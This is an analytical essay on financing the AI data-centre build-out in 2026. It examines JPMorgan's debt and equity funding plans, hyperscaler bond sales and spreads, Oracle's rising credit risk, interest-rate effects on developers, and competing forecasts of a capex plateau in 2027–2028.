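In June, JPMorgan's analysts called the high leverage strategic, meaning that companies could reverse it later. According to 东方财富网, the bank suspected that companies were borrowing heavily to save their cash for a time when the economy was weaker and credit more expensive.

This is believable for the strongest hyperscalers. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that Meta's leverage at the end of 2025 was 25% using the book value of its equity and only 4% using the market value. In August 2026, J.P. Morgan estimated that hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of high-grade bonds, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). A month later, Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan Asset Management said investors' worries about bond supply might be overdone. 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026) reports that her division thought six hyperscalers could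 comfortably add about $1.5 trillion of debt.

The June funding plan also called for only $1 trillion of internal cash over the whole period, although the bank expected the hyperscalers to generate more than $900 billion in 2027 alone. They were already spending almost all their operating cash flow on capex. Some of that capex was unrelated to AI, but the plan's figure still seems too low for the AI share. The strategists probably underestimated how much the companies would fund from their own cash, and so overestimated how much they would need to borrow.

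Still, the 2027 shortfall implied by the bank's forecasts limits how far companies can cut new borrowing, and existing obligations are even harder to reduce. An ordinary fixed-rate bond causes little trouble, since a profitable company can pay the interest until it matures. A lease is less flexible. Meta cannot leave Hyperion without risking a large payment under its guarantee, and the $660 billion of leases outside hyperscalers' accounts equals about two-fifths of the extra debt JPMorgan thought those companies could carry. The subsidiary that owns Beacon Point has even less choice, because rent is its only income.

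JPMorgan's argument is much stronger if a hyperscaler switches because interest rates rise while AI sales stay strong. It could then sell shares or spend more of its own cash. If AI sales disappointed, its cash flow and share price would probably fall just as lenders became nervous.

### The November 2026 revision

Five months later, in late November, JPMorgan's strategists expected the switch for a less favorable reason. They thought debt markets were approaching their capacity, so hyperscalers would have to fund more of the spending themselves. According to 中财网, they estimated that $2.9 trillion of equity, meaning all money that companies do not borrow, would be needed over five years, mostly from the companies' own cash flow.

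If everything else counts as debt, the three plans compare as follows:

| JPMorgan plan | Total | Debt | Equity, including internal cash | Equity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, for 2026–2030 | $5.1 trillion | $3.25 trillion | $1.85 trillion | 36% |
| June 2026, through 2030 | $5.5 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 25% |
| November 2026, for 2027–2031 | $7 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $2.9 trillion | 41% |

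Between June and November 2026, the strategists raised their forecasts for total spending and equity funding by $1.5 trillion each. That left their debt forecast unchanged, even though the new period replaces 2026 with a more expensive year. June's 25% equity share now looks unusual.

The companies can probably afford the larger share. It averages $580 billion a year, less than two-thirds of the operating cash flow JPMorgan expected from the hyperscalers in 2027. But paying it will leave them less for dividends, share buybacks and capex unrelated to AI.

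Private lenders will still have to supply a lot of money. For 2027, the strategists forecast $450 billion of public high-grade debt, $65 billion of leveraged finance and $25 billion to $35 billion of securitised products, against capex of $1.4 trillion. If companies contribute an average year's equity, about $275 billion remains to be funded in that year alone, which is more than Chicago Booth's estimate of all the private credit in AI so far.

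### Lending against chips

In August, JPMorgan described loans secured on AI chips as the next phase of AI finance, three months before the strategists forecast a shift in financing from buildings to chips. The market for these loans might reach several trillion dollars. 金融界 dates this to the end of the century, almost certainly a mistranslation of "the end of the decade".

The market was still small, with specialist computing companies' borrowing against chips and other assets at about $35 billion, according to Chicago Booth. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged one of the newer loans, a $2.6 billion facility for CoreWeave, in August 2026. Under this "delayed draw" loan, the lenders commit the money in advance and CoreWeave takes it as needed to buy and install computing equipment for customers who have already signed contracts.

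CoreWeave's newest debt runs five years, two years longer than its average contract, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) points out in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. If CoreWeave repays the loan in equal yearly parts, it will still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ends. If rental prices fall by 24% a year, roughly as they did for Nvidia's H100 in 2025, new customers will then pay 44% of the original rate. CoreWeave may have earned enough by then to cover the difference, and a shortage of computing could keep prices higher. Lenders at Beacon Point do not face this problem, because the first lease lasts long enough to repay them.

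Lenders have long financed expensive equipment such as aircraft, which airlines often lease. Van Nieuwerburgh considers aircraft an imperfect comparison for chips because chips have shorter useful lives and a new design can make them obsolete. BCLP's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), from another law firm, suggests that a site with access to electrical power, which is scarce, may keep its value even when the owner has to replace the hardware. Only lenders with a claim on the site would benefit from that.

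Nvidia has begun to take on some of the risk. Under its "backstop" programme, it guarantees a neocloud a minimum revenue from its chips and in return receives a share of any revenue above that minimum (SemiAnalysis, *How to Price a GPU Loan*, 2026). The neocloud can still rent the chips to anyone. In an earlier deal of this type, from September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through early 2032.

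A lender can then rely on Nvidia's credit, which is far stronger than the neocloud's. However, Nvidia would have to pay when few customers wanted to rent chips, and its own sales would probably be falling too. The guarantee therefore protects lenders well if one neocloud fails, but less well if the whole industry slumps.

Analysts disagreed about how much a shortage of finance would slow the build-out. In mid-2026, SemiAnalysis considered it one of the biggest obstacles to making large-scale computing widely available. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading laboratories. Both may be right, because Anthropic can get computing through Google and Amazon, while a small neocloud may be unable to borrow without a guarantee from Nvidia.

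## Whether the bond market is holding

JPMorgan's funding plan works only if investors keep buying bonds on terms that borrowers can afford. In the credit note of 16 June, the bank's strategists expected the hyperscalers' profits to keep investors calm while bond sales grew, according to 东方财富网. Three weeks later, Amazon had to offer extra yield to sell $25 billion of bonds.

### How strain would show

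A large company usually sells its bonds within a day. Its banks propose a credit spread, say 130 basis points, and investors place orders. If the orders far exceed the amount on offer, the banks cut the spread, perhaps to 110 basis points, and some investors drop out. If there are too few orders, the company must pay the wider spread or sell less. The ratio of orders to bonds therefore indicates demand, but it overstates it because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want.

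Investors then trade the bonds with one another. If the spread widens, the price falls, and those who bought at the sale will want a wider spread next time. Small changes in the spread matter more to investors than to the borrower. A widening of 15 basis points takes about 1.1% off the price of a ten-year bond. If the bond pays 80 basis points more than US government bonds (Treasuries), that loss exceeds a year of the extra yield. On a new $25 billion sale, the same 15 basis points would cost Amazon $37.5 million a year, a very small amount for a company of its size.

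Rating agencies tend to act after bond prices have moved. The most damaging downgrade is from BBB- to BB+, because it takes a company out of investment grade, and many insurers and bond funds are allowed to hold little or no debt below it. Some would have to sell, and the company would have to borrow from investors who demand much higher yields.

### The June evidence

Hamid's team had counted $300 billion of AI-related bonds since November, which shows that lenders were buying but not what interest they charged. Nvidia's sale on 15 June is better evidence of demand. Mealha (2026) notes in *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021* that it was the company's first in five years. Nvidia had planned to borrow $20 billion and raised the amount to $25 billion when orders reached about $85 billion, according to Profit's *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale*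 (2026). The company wanted to add to its cash and set a benchmark for its borrowing costs.

Orders came to 3.4 times the bonds sold, close to the average for hyperscaler bond sales in the first half of the year. *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* (Jackson and Liu, 2026) puts that average at 3.5 to 4.5 times. Jackson and Liu work at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which published the article.

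Dulake attributed the narrow spreads to investors buying for total yield. Suppose an insurer needs to earn 5.5% to meet its promises to customers. If Treasuries yield 5%, a corporate bond with a spread of 80 basis points yields 5.8%, and the insurer can buy it without worrying much about whether 80 basis points is enough for the risk. Dulake added in the J.P. Morgan podcast that government finances had weakened, so the "risk-free" bond was perhaps a little riskier than before. If so, a narrow spread over Treasuries need not mean that investors were complacent about companies.

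His explanation still fitted the market in November. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) put the average high-grade spread at just under 80 basis points, while total yields were near the 80th percentile for the past decade. Brill runs North American high-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, which may own the bonds he discusses.

But most of that yield comes from the yield on US Treasuries. If the economy weakened and Treasury yields fell, the total yield could fall just as companies became more likely to default. Investors who had bought for the yield would then have less reason to keep the bonds.

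The average spread is also a poor gauge of AI borrowers. 金融界 reports that six hyperscalers made up about 5% of the American high-grade bond index in September, twice their share two years earlier. If the spreads on all their bonds widened by 15 basis points, the index average would rise by less than one basis point.

### Whether JPMorgan underestimated the borrowing

In June, JPMorgan forecast that hyperscalers would issue $150 billion of bonds in the United States and the equivalent of $100 billion abroad in 2026. Later figures for the year run as high as $368 billion, but they aren't directly comparable with the forecast because they count different things. The broadest figure for the big companies is Cembalest's, which includes Nvidia and the separate companies whose data-centre leases the hyperscalers back (Tiarsmith, 2026, *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury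 Borrowing*).

| Date | Source | What it counts | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | JPMorgan Global Research, from Estrada | Hyperscalers' bonds in the US and abroad | $250 billion forecast |
| 5 August | Jackson and Liu | Corporate bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | $194 billion by midyear, $279 billion forecast |
| 7 August | Spear's team at JPMorgan, from 金融界 | Hyperscalers' bonds, apparently including about $85 billion for data-centre projects | $317 billion forecast |
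| September | Cembalest, from Tiarsmith | Debt of five hyperscalers and Nvidia, including separate companies | About $320 billion so far |
| Late November | Hamid and Rosenbaum, from 中财网 | Public high-grade bonds that pay for AI capex, from any company | $368 billion |
| 30 November | Brill | Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | $229 billion, including $71 billion in foreign currencies |

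The June forecast was probably close for the hyperscalers' own bonds. Brill lists $158 billion in dollars, slightly more than JPMorgan expected, and $71 billion in other currencies, rather less than it expected. His figures may leave out some autumn sales. If Spear's $317 billion includes the $85 billion of project debt, her team expected $232 billion from the companies themselves, almost the same as Brill's total of $229 billion. Jackson and Liu's full-year estimate is 12% above the June forecast.

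The Chinese report of Spear's note is unclear about whether the $317 billion includes the project debt. If it doesn't, the team had raised the forecast for hyperscalers by about a quarter in less than two months.

November's $368 billion is not comparable with the June forecast of $250 billion, because it includes other borrowers' high-grade bonds. Adding Nvidia's $25 billion and Spear's $85 billion of projects brings the June figure to $360 billion, so the difference in scope can explain nearly all of the gap. In June, JPMorgan also expected about $170 billion of debt from data-centre and chip companies outside the core high-grade market, and some of that may now be in the November count.

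JPMorgan therefore underestimated 2026 capex by much more than it underestimated bond sales. The hyperscalers seem to have paid for most of the extra spending with cash, new shares and leases. Even so, their borrowing grew very fast. Jackson and Liu counted only $17 billion of hyperscaler bonds in 2024 and $109 billion in 2025.

Other companies were also borrowing heavily. American corporate bond sales reached $1.9 trillion by the end of August, up 30% from a year earlier. Brill attributes the supply of long-dated bonds to mergers as well as technology. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by late October, the year's sales had passed the record set during the pandemic.

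### The summer of 2026

Amazon's bond sale on 7 July surprised the market. It brought the company's borrowing for the year to $92 billion, the most of any hyperscaler. Amazon offered 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on the longest bonds, but Fortune (2026) reports that orders were only 2.5 times the bonds on offer, down from 3.2 times at Amazon's March sale.

Jackson and Liu give a lower figure, 1.4 times, for the first surprise hyperscaler sale of the second half, which must be the same sale. Orders usually shrink during a sale, so one source may have counted them at their peak and the other at the end. Or Jackson and Liu may have counted only the orders in excess of the bonds available, which would reduce 2.5 times to 1.5. By either figure, demand had weakened since the spring, but nobody reported a failed sale, and Amazon raised its $25 billion.

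Amazon's new bonds traded weakly, and some hyperscalers' spreads widened by 15 basis points, after the market had absorbed about $75 billion of additional supply in June and July. The spreads had partly narrowed again by 7 August, when Spear's team reported on them.

Technology companies had long paid less to borrow than the average high-grade company because they had strong profits and little debt, but by August they were paying more than average. Jackson and Liu call this a reversal of the sector's "long-held premium status".

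S&P's downgrade of Oracle was a more serious sign because it reflected Oracle's own finances, not just the number of bonds for sale. Oracle's spread was already close to those of companies below investment grade. Spear's team still kept recommending the bonds. "We are willing to be patient," she said, as translated from 金融界's Chinese report.

### JPMorgan's reply

In an August report, the bank's credit analysts estimated that hyperscalers could sell another $1.7 trillion of high-grade bonds before investors worried about owning too much of their debt, according to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*. The analysts attributed the wider spreads to investors "trying to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance". Investors were demanding higher yields and better terms, as they normally do when a borrower keeps selling bonds.

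The estimate is about concentration, meaning how much investors lend to any one company. An insurer with $100 billion of bonds, for example, might cap its lending to any one company at $1 billion. If it already holds $600 million of Amazon's bonds, it can buy another $400 million. Adding up such allowances across investors gives a limit for the market. JPMorgan said that insurers had not reached their limits and that the high-grade market was much less concentrated than in earlier credit cycles.

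Room under a limit does not show whether investors will buy, or at what price. An investor allowed to lend Amazon another $400 million may still refuse to at 80 basis points. Asset Management's similar figure of $1.5 trillion is instead an estimate of how much debt the companies could carry without much strain on their finances.

Jackson and Liu were less confident than the research analysts. They expected "some indigestion", though not a credit crisis, and read the companies' foreign bond sales as an admission that investors in dollar bonds "cannot comfortably absorb the supply ahead". Foreign demand was strong. In February, Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds and received orders for nearly ten times that amount, mostly from pension funds and insurers. European pension funds want very long bonds because they must pay pensions far into the future, while American demand for such bonds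 is narrower.

It is hard to tell whether supply or creditworthiness caused the widening, because the two are connected. Jackson and Liu found that spreads had closely followed the hyperscalers' free cash flow. A company with negative free cash flow has weaker finances and needs to sell more bonds, so lenders have two reasons to charge it more. The partial recovery in early August supports JPMorgan's view that supply was the main problem, since free cash flow did not improve that week.

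Brill's figures also suggest that most hyperscalers were still strong borrowers. Since the end of 2024, their debt had risen by $365 billion and their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by $323 billion. Those earnings exclude capex, so they make companies that buy a lot of chips look stronger than their cash flow does. Invesco expects the group's free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, which would let borrowing decline from 2028.

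JPMorgan forecasts $450 billion of high-grade AI debt in 2027. At that annual rate, $1.7 trillion would last just under four years, or longer in practice because other companies will sell some of those bonds. Yet by late November, the bank's strategists thought debt markets were nearing their capacity and expected most projects to borrow about 60% of their cost starting in 2027, down from 70% to 95% in 2026. They were considering every kind of AI debt, so they did not directly contradict the August estimate, but they no longer treated willing lenders as plentiful.

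Brill was holding back money in November because he expected AI bonds to get even cheaper. He said lenders increasingly wanted completed buildings, faster repayment and stronger leases. As a buyer, he benefits from lower prices, but his caution also shows how lenders can keep lending while gradually charging more.

### Competition with the US government

Pension funds and insurers that buy 30-year bonds from Amazon could buy 30-year Treasuries instead. When companies and the government both borrow more for long periods, they compete for the same money, and both may have to pay higher interest rates.

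Cembalest measured this in "ten-year equivalents", which adjust each bond for its sensitivity to interest rates. A 30-year bond loses almost twice as much value as a ten-year bond when yields rise by the same amount, so $1 billion of 30-year bonds counts as about $1.8 billion of ten-year bonds. On this measure, the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued roughly $303 billion of long-dated debt by September, equal to 68% of the government's new long-dated borrowing in 2026.

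The 68% figure leaves out the government's shorter-term borrowing, which is much larger. In the June podcast, Jay Barry, JPMorgan's head of global rates strategy, put the federal deficit at 6% of GDP, or nearly $2 trillion a year. AI companies matter to the market for long bonds, but the government is by far the bigger borrower.

The hyperscalers have another problem because they borrowed so little in the past. When a bank's bond matures, investors can put the money into the bank's next bond. Few hyperscaler bonds mature soon, so each new sale needs money from elsewhere. Jeffrey Papai, a Goldman Sachs credit trader, called 2027 the real stress test for this reason. In his scenario, hyperscalers and chip companies issue about $340 billion in new bonds, excluding debt for data-centre projects. Asset Management's Aliaga was less worried about supply and thought long-term borrowing might even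 make the boom more sustainable.

There is little evidence so far that AI debt has pushed up Treasury yields. Barry attributed the rise in long-term yields in the first half of 2026 entirely to changes in expected central-bank policy. He also said that price-sensitive investors had been replacing central banks and foreign governments as buyers of Treasuries. These investors are more likely to switch to a company's bonds if the yield is high enough, so competition from corporate bonds may matter more than it used to. *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that specialists were still debating the effect on interest rates in mid-November.

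### Rising interest rates

In June, JPMorgan misjudged the path of interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them in the second half of 2026. Bassi had expected it to wait until September 2027, although he said a rise could come as early as December 2026. J.P. Morgan Asset Management had thought the Fed might cut rates modestly in 2027. By 1 September, expectations of further rises and persistent inflation had pushed Treasury yields to their highest since 2008.

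On 2 December, JPMorgan forecast three more quarter-point Fed rate rises, in December, January and March, according to 东方财富网's *摩根大通2027年展望* (2026). These would raise the Fed's target range from 3.75–4.00% to 4.50–4.75%. The bank expected the ten-year Treasury yield to reach about 5.10% in the first quarter of 2027 and fall to 4.95% by the end of the year.

Dulake had warned that early rate rises might widen spreads a little. In November, Brill found spreads still narrow across the high-grade market, with no visible lasting effect from the rises. Higher rates helped attract new buyers by raising total yields. Existing bondholders lost money on paper because their older bonds paid less than new ones.

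The direct cost of higher interest rates is small for the strongest hyperscalers. If companies borrow $450 billion in 2027 and pay three-quarters of a point more because of the Fed, their interest bill rises by about $3.4 billion a year. The hyperscalers' operating cash flow alone should exceed $900 billion. The interest on their existing fixed-rate bonds doesn't change.

Developers have much less room. JPMorgan estimated in December that leased data centres earned only 11% to 12% a year on their cost, while private credit and debt below investment grade cost about 10%. Suppose a building earns 11.5% and the developer borrows 85% of the cost:

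| Interest rate on the debt | Interest, as a share of the building's cost | Left for the owner | Owner's return on a 15% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.55% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 40% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 3.0% | 20% |
| 10.75% | 9.1% | 2.4% | 16% |

These returns are before the owner repays any of the loan. Three Fed rate rises would cut the owner's return by about a fifth if the developer had to pay the full increase, and fewer projects would be worth starting. The first row uses JPMorgan's figure for investment-grade debt. That figure looks too high for an average company, because a Treasury yield of about 5% plus a spread below 80 basis points comes to less than 6%. It is closer to what Beacon Point's bonds pay, and it shows why developers want a tenant whose credit can earn their bonds an investment-grade rating.

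JPMorgan still expected high-grade spreads to narrow gradually in 2027 and forecast a 7.1% total return on high-grade bonds. But it called excessive tightening by central banks the greatest risk of the year. Its economists saw a 30% chance that rate rises would strain financial markets enough in 2027 or 2028 to make the Fed pause early. In its 2027 outlook, J.P. Morgan Asset Management also thought higher rates and the hyperscalers' new dependence on capital markets could slow the build-out.

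### Oracle in December

By then, Oracle was paying more to borrow than the other large hyperscalers. On 4 December, its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. If Treasuries yield 5%, that is a spread of about 3.5 percentage points, more than four times the high-grade average at the end of November.

The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years reached a record 385 basis points the same day, or $385,000 a year for $10 million of bonds. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implies a default probability of about 6% a year, or 27% over five years. The true figure is probably lower, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk. The price can also rise when lenders and suppliers rush to buy this insurance.

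The immediate cause was reports that OpenAI, Oracle's most important AI customer, had fallen nearly 20% short of its revenue goal for the fourth quarter. Investors saw little danger to Oracle's sales over the next twelve months, 王 reports, but doubted its target of $225 billion for 2030. They also sold other AI companies' bonds.

Oracle is more exposed than its rivals because it had less cash coming in. Tiarsmith gives its capex as $55.7 billion, against operating cash flow of $32 billion, and cites a projection of negative free cash flow through 2029. S&P now rates it BBB-, so one more downgrade would take it below investment grade. If other agencies agreed, the main high-grade indices would drop its bonds, and funds that follow those indices would have to sell them. Spear's patience in August has not been justified so far, since the record price of default insurance means investors now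 see more risk in Oracle's debt than they did then.

Ehsan (2026) reports in *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* that a Manhattan judge has refused to dismiss a lawsuit by some Oracle bondholders, who allege that the company hid how much it depended on OpenAI. The next stage could force Oracle to hand over figures it has never published. The ruling does not mean that the allegation is true, but other lenders have reason to follow the case because they have also lent against OpenAI contracts whose terms they may not fully know.

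## How long the spending can keep growing

In June, JPMorgan expected hyperscaler capex to keep rising quickly through 2027. Five months later, according to 东方财富网, the bank's credit strategists Hamid and Rosenbaum expected AI capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and its growth to slow sharply after that, with little or no growth from quarter to quarter by early 2028.

Spending of $1.4 trillion a year would still be about twice the 2026 level, but a plateau there would end the sales growth that equipment suppliers get from rising spending.

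### The level of spending and its growth

Suppose annual capex rises from $0.7 trillion to $1.4 trillion, stays there for a year and then falls by a tenth:

| Year | Capex | Direct addition to growth in demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.7 trillion | – |
| 2 | $1.4 trillion | +$0.7 trillion |
| 3 | $1.4 trillion | None |
| 4 | $1.26 trillion | −$0.14 trillion |

In the third year, spending matches the second year's record and the world adds just as much new computing capacity, but sales by chipmakers and builders don't grow. If investors priced these companies' shares for another doubling, flat sales will disappoint them even though nobody has cancelled anything.

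The effect is stronger further up the supply chain. A chipmaker with 100 machines might replace ten of them every year. If demand for its chips doubles, it buys 110 machines, 100 to expand and ten as replacements. When demand then levels off, it needs only about 20 replacements a year. Its sales are flat, but its orders for machines have fallen by more than 80%.

As AI spending has risen, suppliers have made proportionately larger gains. The memory-chip maker Micron reported in June that its quarterly revenue had risen 346% and its profit was nearly 15 times as high as a year earlier, according to Estrada. JPMorgan expects semiconductor companies to provide about 60% of the growth in S&P 500 earnings in 2027 and 42% in 2028, 东方财富网 reports. The 2028 figure would be hard to reach if chip sales stopped growing early that year.

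### AI spending and GDP

GDP measures what a country produces in a year, so GDP growth also depends on the change in capex. Imports reduce the effect. If a company buys a $4 million rack of chips from Taiwan for a data centre in Texas, statisticians add $4 million to American investment and subtract $4 million for imports, so American GDP doesn't change.

Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of the campus that Van Nieuwerburgh describes. If builders import all of it, only a third of their spending adds to American GDP. Suppose AI capex in the United States doubles from $450 billion to $900 billion in 2027, in an economy of about $32 trillion:

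| | Change in capex | Change after imports | Direct effect on GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027: capex doubles | +$450 billion | +$150 billion | +0.5 points |
| 2028: capex stays flat | None | None | None |
| 2028: capex falls by 10% | −$90 billion | −$30 billion | −0.1 points |

The research firm Capital Economics expects something like the last row of the table. Its chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood, forecasts that AI investment will fall by about 10% in 2028 and reduce American GDP growth by 0.1 percentage points, according to 东方财富网. If her figure measures the same thing as the table, growth would be about 0.6 points lower than in 2027, because the economy would also lose the half-point it had gained from the doubling.

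Her colleague Neil Shearing estimates that a pullback would slow U.S. growth by more, about 0.3 points, in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). He too thinks the slowdown would be manageable, partly because American factories make less of the equipment than they did in the dot-com boom.

The countries that do make it would take more of the loss, and Shearing names Taiwan and South Korea. *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits* (Shalal and Wee, 2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, described in October how Asia gains from the investment. A week earlier, the Asean+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors East and South-East Asian economies, warned that an AI slowdown could weigh heavily on the region, according to Morningstar's *Asia's Growth Vulnerable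 to AI-Related Demand, Amro Says* (2026).

Economists disagree about how much of America's economic growth already comes from AI. In July, Shearing (2026), in *AI now a key driver of growth*, attributed about a third of the past year's growth to it. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, put the share at 65% for 2026 up to mid-November, 凤凰网 reports. The estimates cover different periods, and such figures also depend on whether the economist subtracts imports and counts the extra spending of people who own AI shares.

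That extra spending may matter as much as the construction. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, treats it and investment as the two main ways AI adds to growth. JPMorgan calculates that American households became $20.6 trillion richer in the four quarters to mid-2026, and attributes a considerable part of the gain to AI shares. If AI shares accounted for half of it, and households spent two cents of each dollar of that half, they spent about $200 billion more. That is more than the $150 billion a doubling of capex adds in the table.

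### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Goldman Sachs is more optimistic about 2028 than JPMorgan's credit strategists. 钛媒体 reported Goldman's latest forecast on 4 December in *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元*. The two banks' forecasts measure different things, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals.

| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan credit strategists | AI capex worldwide | About $0.7 trillion (implied) | $1.4 trillion | Much slower growth, then flat |
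| JPMorgan equity analysts | All capex of seven companies | $914 billion | $1.71 trillion (+87%) | $2.03 trillion (+19%) |
| Goldman Sachs | AI infrastructure worldwide | $861 billion | $1.34 trillion (+56%) | $2.01 trillion (+50%) |
| Morgan Stanley | Capex of cloud companies | – | – | +12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | – | Slower growth | About −10% |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX.

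JPMorgan's two teams disagree less than they seem to. If quarterly capex rose in equal steps from $260 billion in the first quarter of 2027 to $440 billion in the fourth, it would total $1.4 trillion for the year. If it then stayed at $440 billion a quarter, capex in 2028 would be $1.76 trillion, or 26% higher, without growing in any quarter of that year. The equity analysts' 19% growth figure is therefore compatible with a plateau that begins around the end of 2027. But the credit strategists' $7 trillion for 2027 to 2031 averages only $1.4 trillion a year, which implies a later decline unless capex rises less in 2028 than in this example.

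Goldman expects the industry to add 35 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 57 in 2028, a total of 92. JPMorgan's strategists expect 151 gigawatts over five years. If the banks measure capacity the same way and both are right, builders would add an average of fewer than 20 gigawatts a year from 2029 to 2031, about what Goldman estimates for 2026.

Goldman thinks the market may be pricing in the peak too early. But it considers only about 35 of the gigawatts in its 2028 forecast relatively low-risk. The rest depends on projects that have not started construction. If none of those went ahead, builders would add as much capacity in 2028 as in 2027, and Goldman's forecast would look much like JPMorgan's plateau.

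In its November outlook, Goldman also expected the strongest boost to come earlier. It forecast that global AI investment, a broader measure, would be $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, and would rise most as a share of GDP in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). In the December forecast, by contrast, spending grows more in dollar terms in 2028 than in 2027.

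There is good reason to distrust forecasts of a slowdown, because analysts recently had to revise one sharply upward. In June, the consensus was that hyperscaler capex would grow by 84% in 2026 but only 22% in 2027, to $920 billion, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. In its 2027 outlook, J.P. Morgan Asset Management put consensus growth at 93% for 2026 and 44% for 2027, and thought analysts would probably raise the 2027 figure again. Analysts could also raise their forecasts for 2028.

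Goldman's June forecast was better than the consensus because it did not rely on the companies' own plans. Its base case of $1.1 trillion for 2027 assumed that AI infrastructure investment would reach a share of GDP similar to the railway and car booms. Its highest case, $1.4 trillion, estimated what the companies could pay for from cash flow and the high-grade bond market. JPMorgan's equity analysts now expect more than $1.4 trillion, though their forecast covers two extra companies.

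Some forecasters expect the slowdown sooner. The London research firm Entext thinks hyperscaler capex will grow by only about 25% in 2027, half the rate Goldman expects. There are also early signs of restraint in China. Alibaba has said it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, and Tencent is considering how to get more from its AI spending in 2028. These companies contribute much less to the total than the American hyperscalers, so their caution is only weak evidence of a global slowdown.

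### Whether a slowdown would be benign

JPMorgan still described the AI cycle as far from over in its 2 December outlook. It argued that companies and households were at an early stage of using AI, and that existing computing capacity met only part of the potential demand. It estimated the annualised revenue of language-model providers at nearly $150 billion. These points support building more data centres, but they do not mean that companies must build more each year than the year before.

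The bank's economists, led by Michael Feroli, expected the cycle's help to the American economy to fade sooner. In an outlook published on 19 November, Feroli wrote that AI's boost to total demand might peak in 2026. He expected AI capex to grow slightly more slowly in 2027 and thought any slowdown would be mild.

Feroli's first point is hard to reconcile with his colleagues' numbers. The equity analysts expect the seven companies' capex to rise by $792 billion in 2027, while the increase in 2026 was probably no more than about $500 billion. Capex would therefore add more to demand in 2027, even though its percentage growth would slow a little. Feroli may expect imports to absorb more of the increase. He may also be counting consumer spending, since the bank doubts that share prices will enrich households as much as they have so far.

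Feroli expects a mild slowdown because he thinks other parts of the economy will take over as sources of growth. Cheaper petrol should leave consumers with more to spend, and the bank expects businesses to invest more outside technology. It forecasts that the American economy will grow by nearly 2% in 2027, although it expects growth in consumer spending to fall from 2.6% to 1.7%. Feroli acknowledged that people worry more about a source of growth when the economy depends on it alone.

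Aditya Bhave's team at Bank of America considered two outcomes, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资越过峰值* (2026). If AI investment keeps growing by more than 10% a year, it will push up demand and wages. If it collapses, share prices, consumer spending and employment will fall, making a recession more likely and forcing the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates.

The two banks describe different events, and a rough calculation shows why the severity of a collapse would depend on share prices. Suppose the economy would grow by 2% with AI capex flat at $900 billion, but companies halve that spending. After accounting for imports, GDP growth falls by about 0.5 points, which is painful for builders but far from a recession. If falling share prices also cut household wealth by $10 trillion, and households spend two cents less per dollar lost, growth falls by another 0.6 points.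 That leaves about 0.9%, before counting lay-offs or reduced lending.

Stephen Brown, Capital Economics' chief North America economist, doubts that capex would fall so abruptly. Data centres take a long time to build, and developers have reason to finish them as long as demand for AI keeps growing. He also says technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut. Still, he lists falling AI shares as a risk to consumer spending. His forecast of no recession depends on firm demand for AI services, which might disappear in Bank of America's collapse scenario.

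The federal government may do less to support the economy in 2027. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects the resulting gridlock to prevent further fiscal stimulus. A severe recession could change that, but the Federal Reserve would probably have to act first.

### Power, chips and permits

JPMorgan argues that power shortages, slow grid connections and permitting problems delay construction but do not mean that demand is weakening. This is mostly right, though a long enough delay can end a project.

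Waits for power and grid connections usually delay spending on chips as well as on the building, because a company has little reason to buy chips before it can switch them on. A chip with a six-year life loses a sixth of that life during a year in storage. The company therefore holds its chip order until the grid connection is ready, which moves about two-thirds of the project's spending into a later year.

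A developer may not be able to wait for a tenant. If it borrows 85% of the cost of a $1.5 billion building at 6.55%, each year without a tenant costs it about $84 million in interest once the loan is fully drawn. That is more than a third of its $225 million stake. At the 10% that weaker borrowers pay, the interest is about $128 million. A hyperscaler can easily absorb that cost, but a small developer may have to sell or abandon the site.

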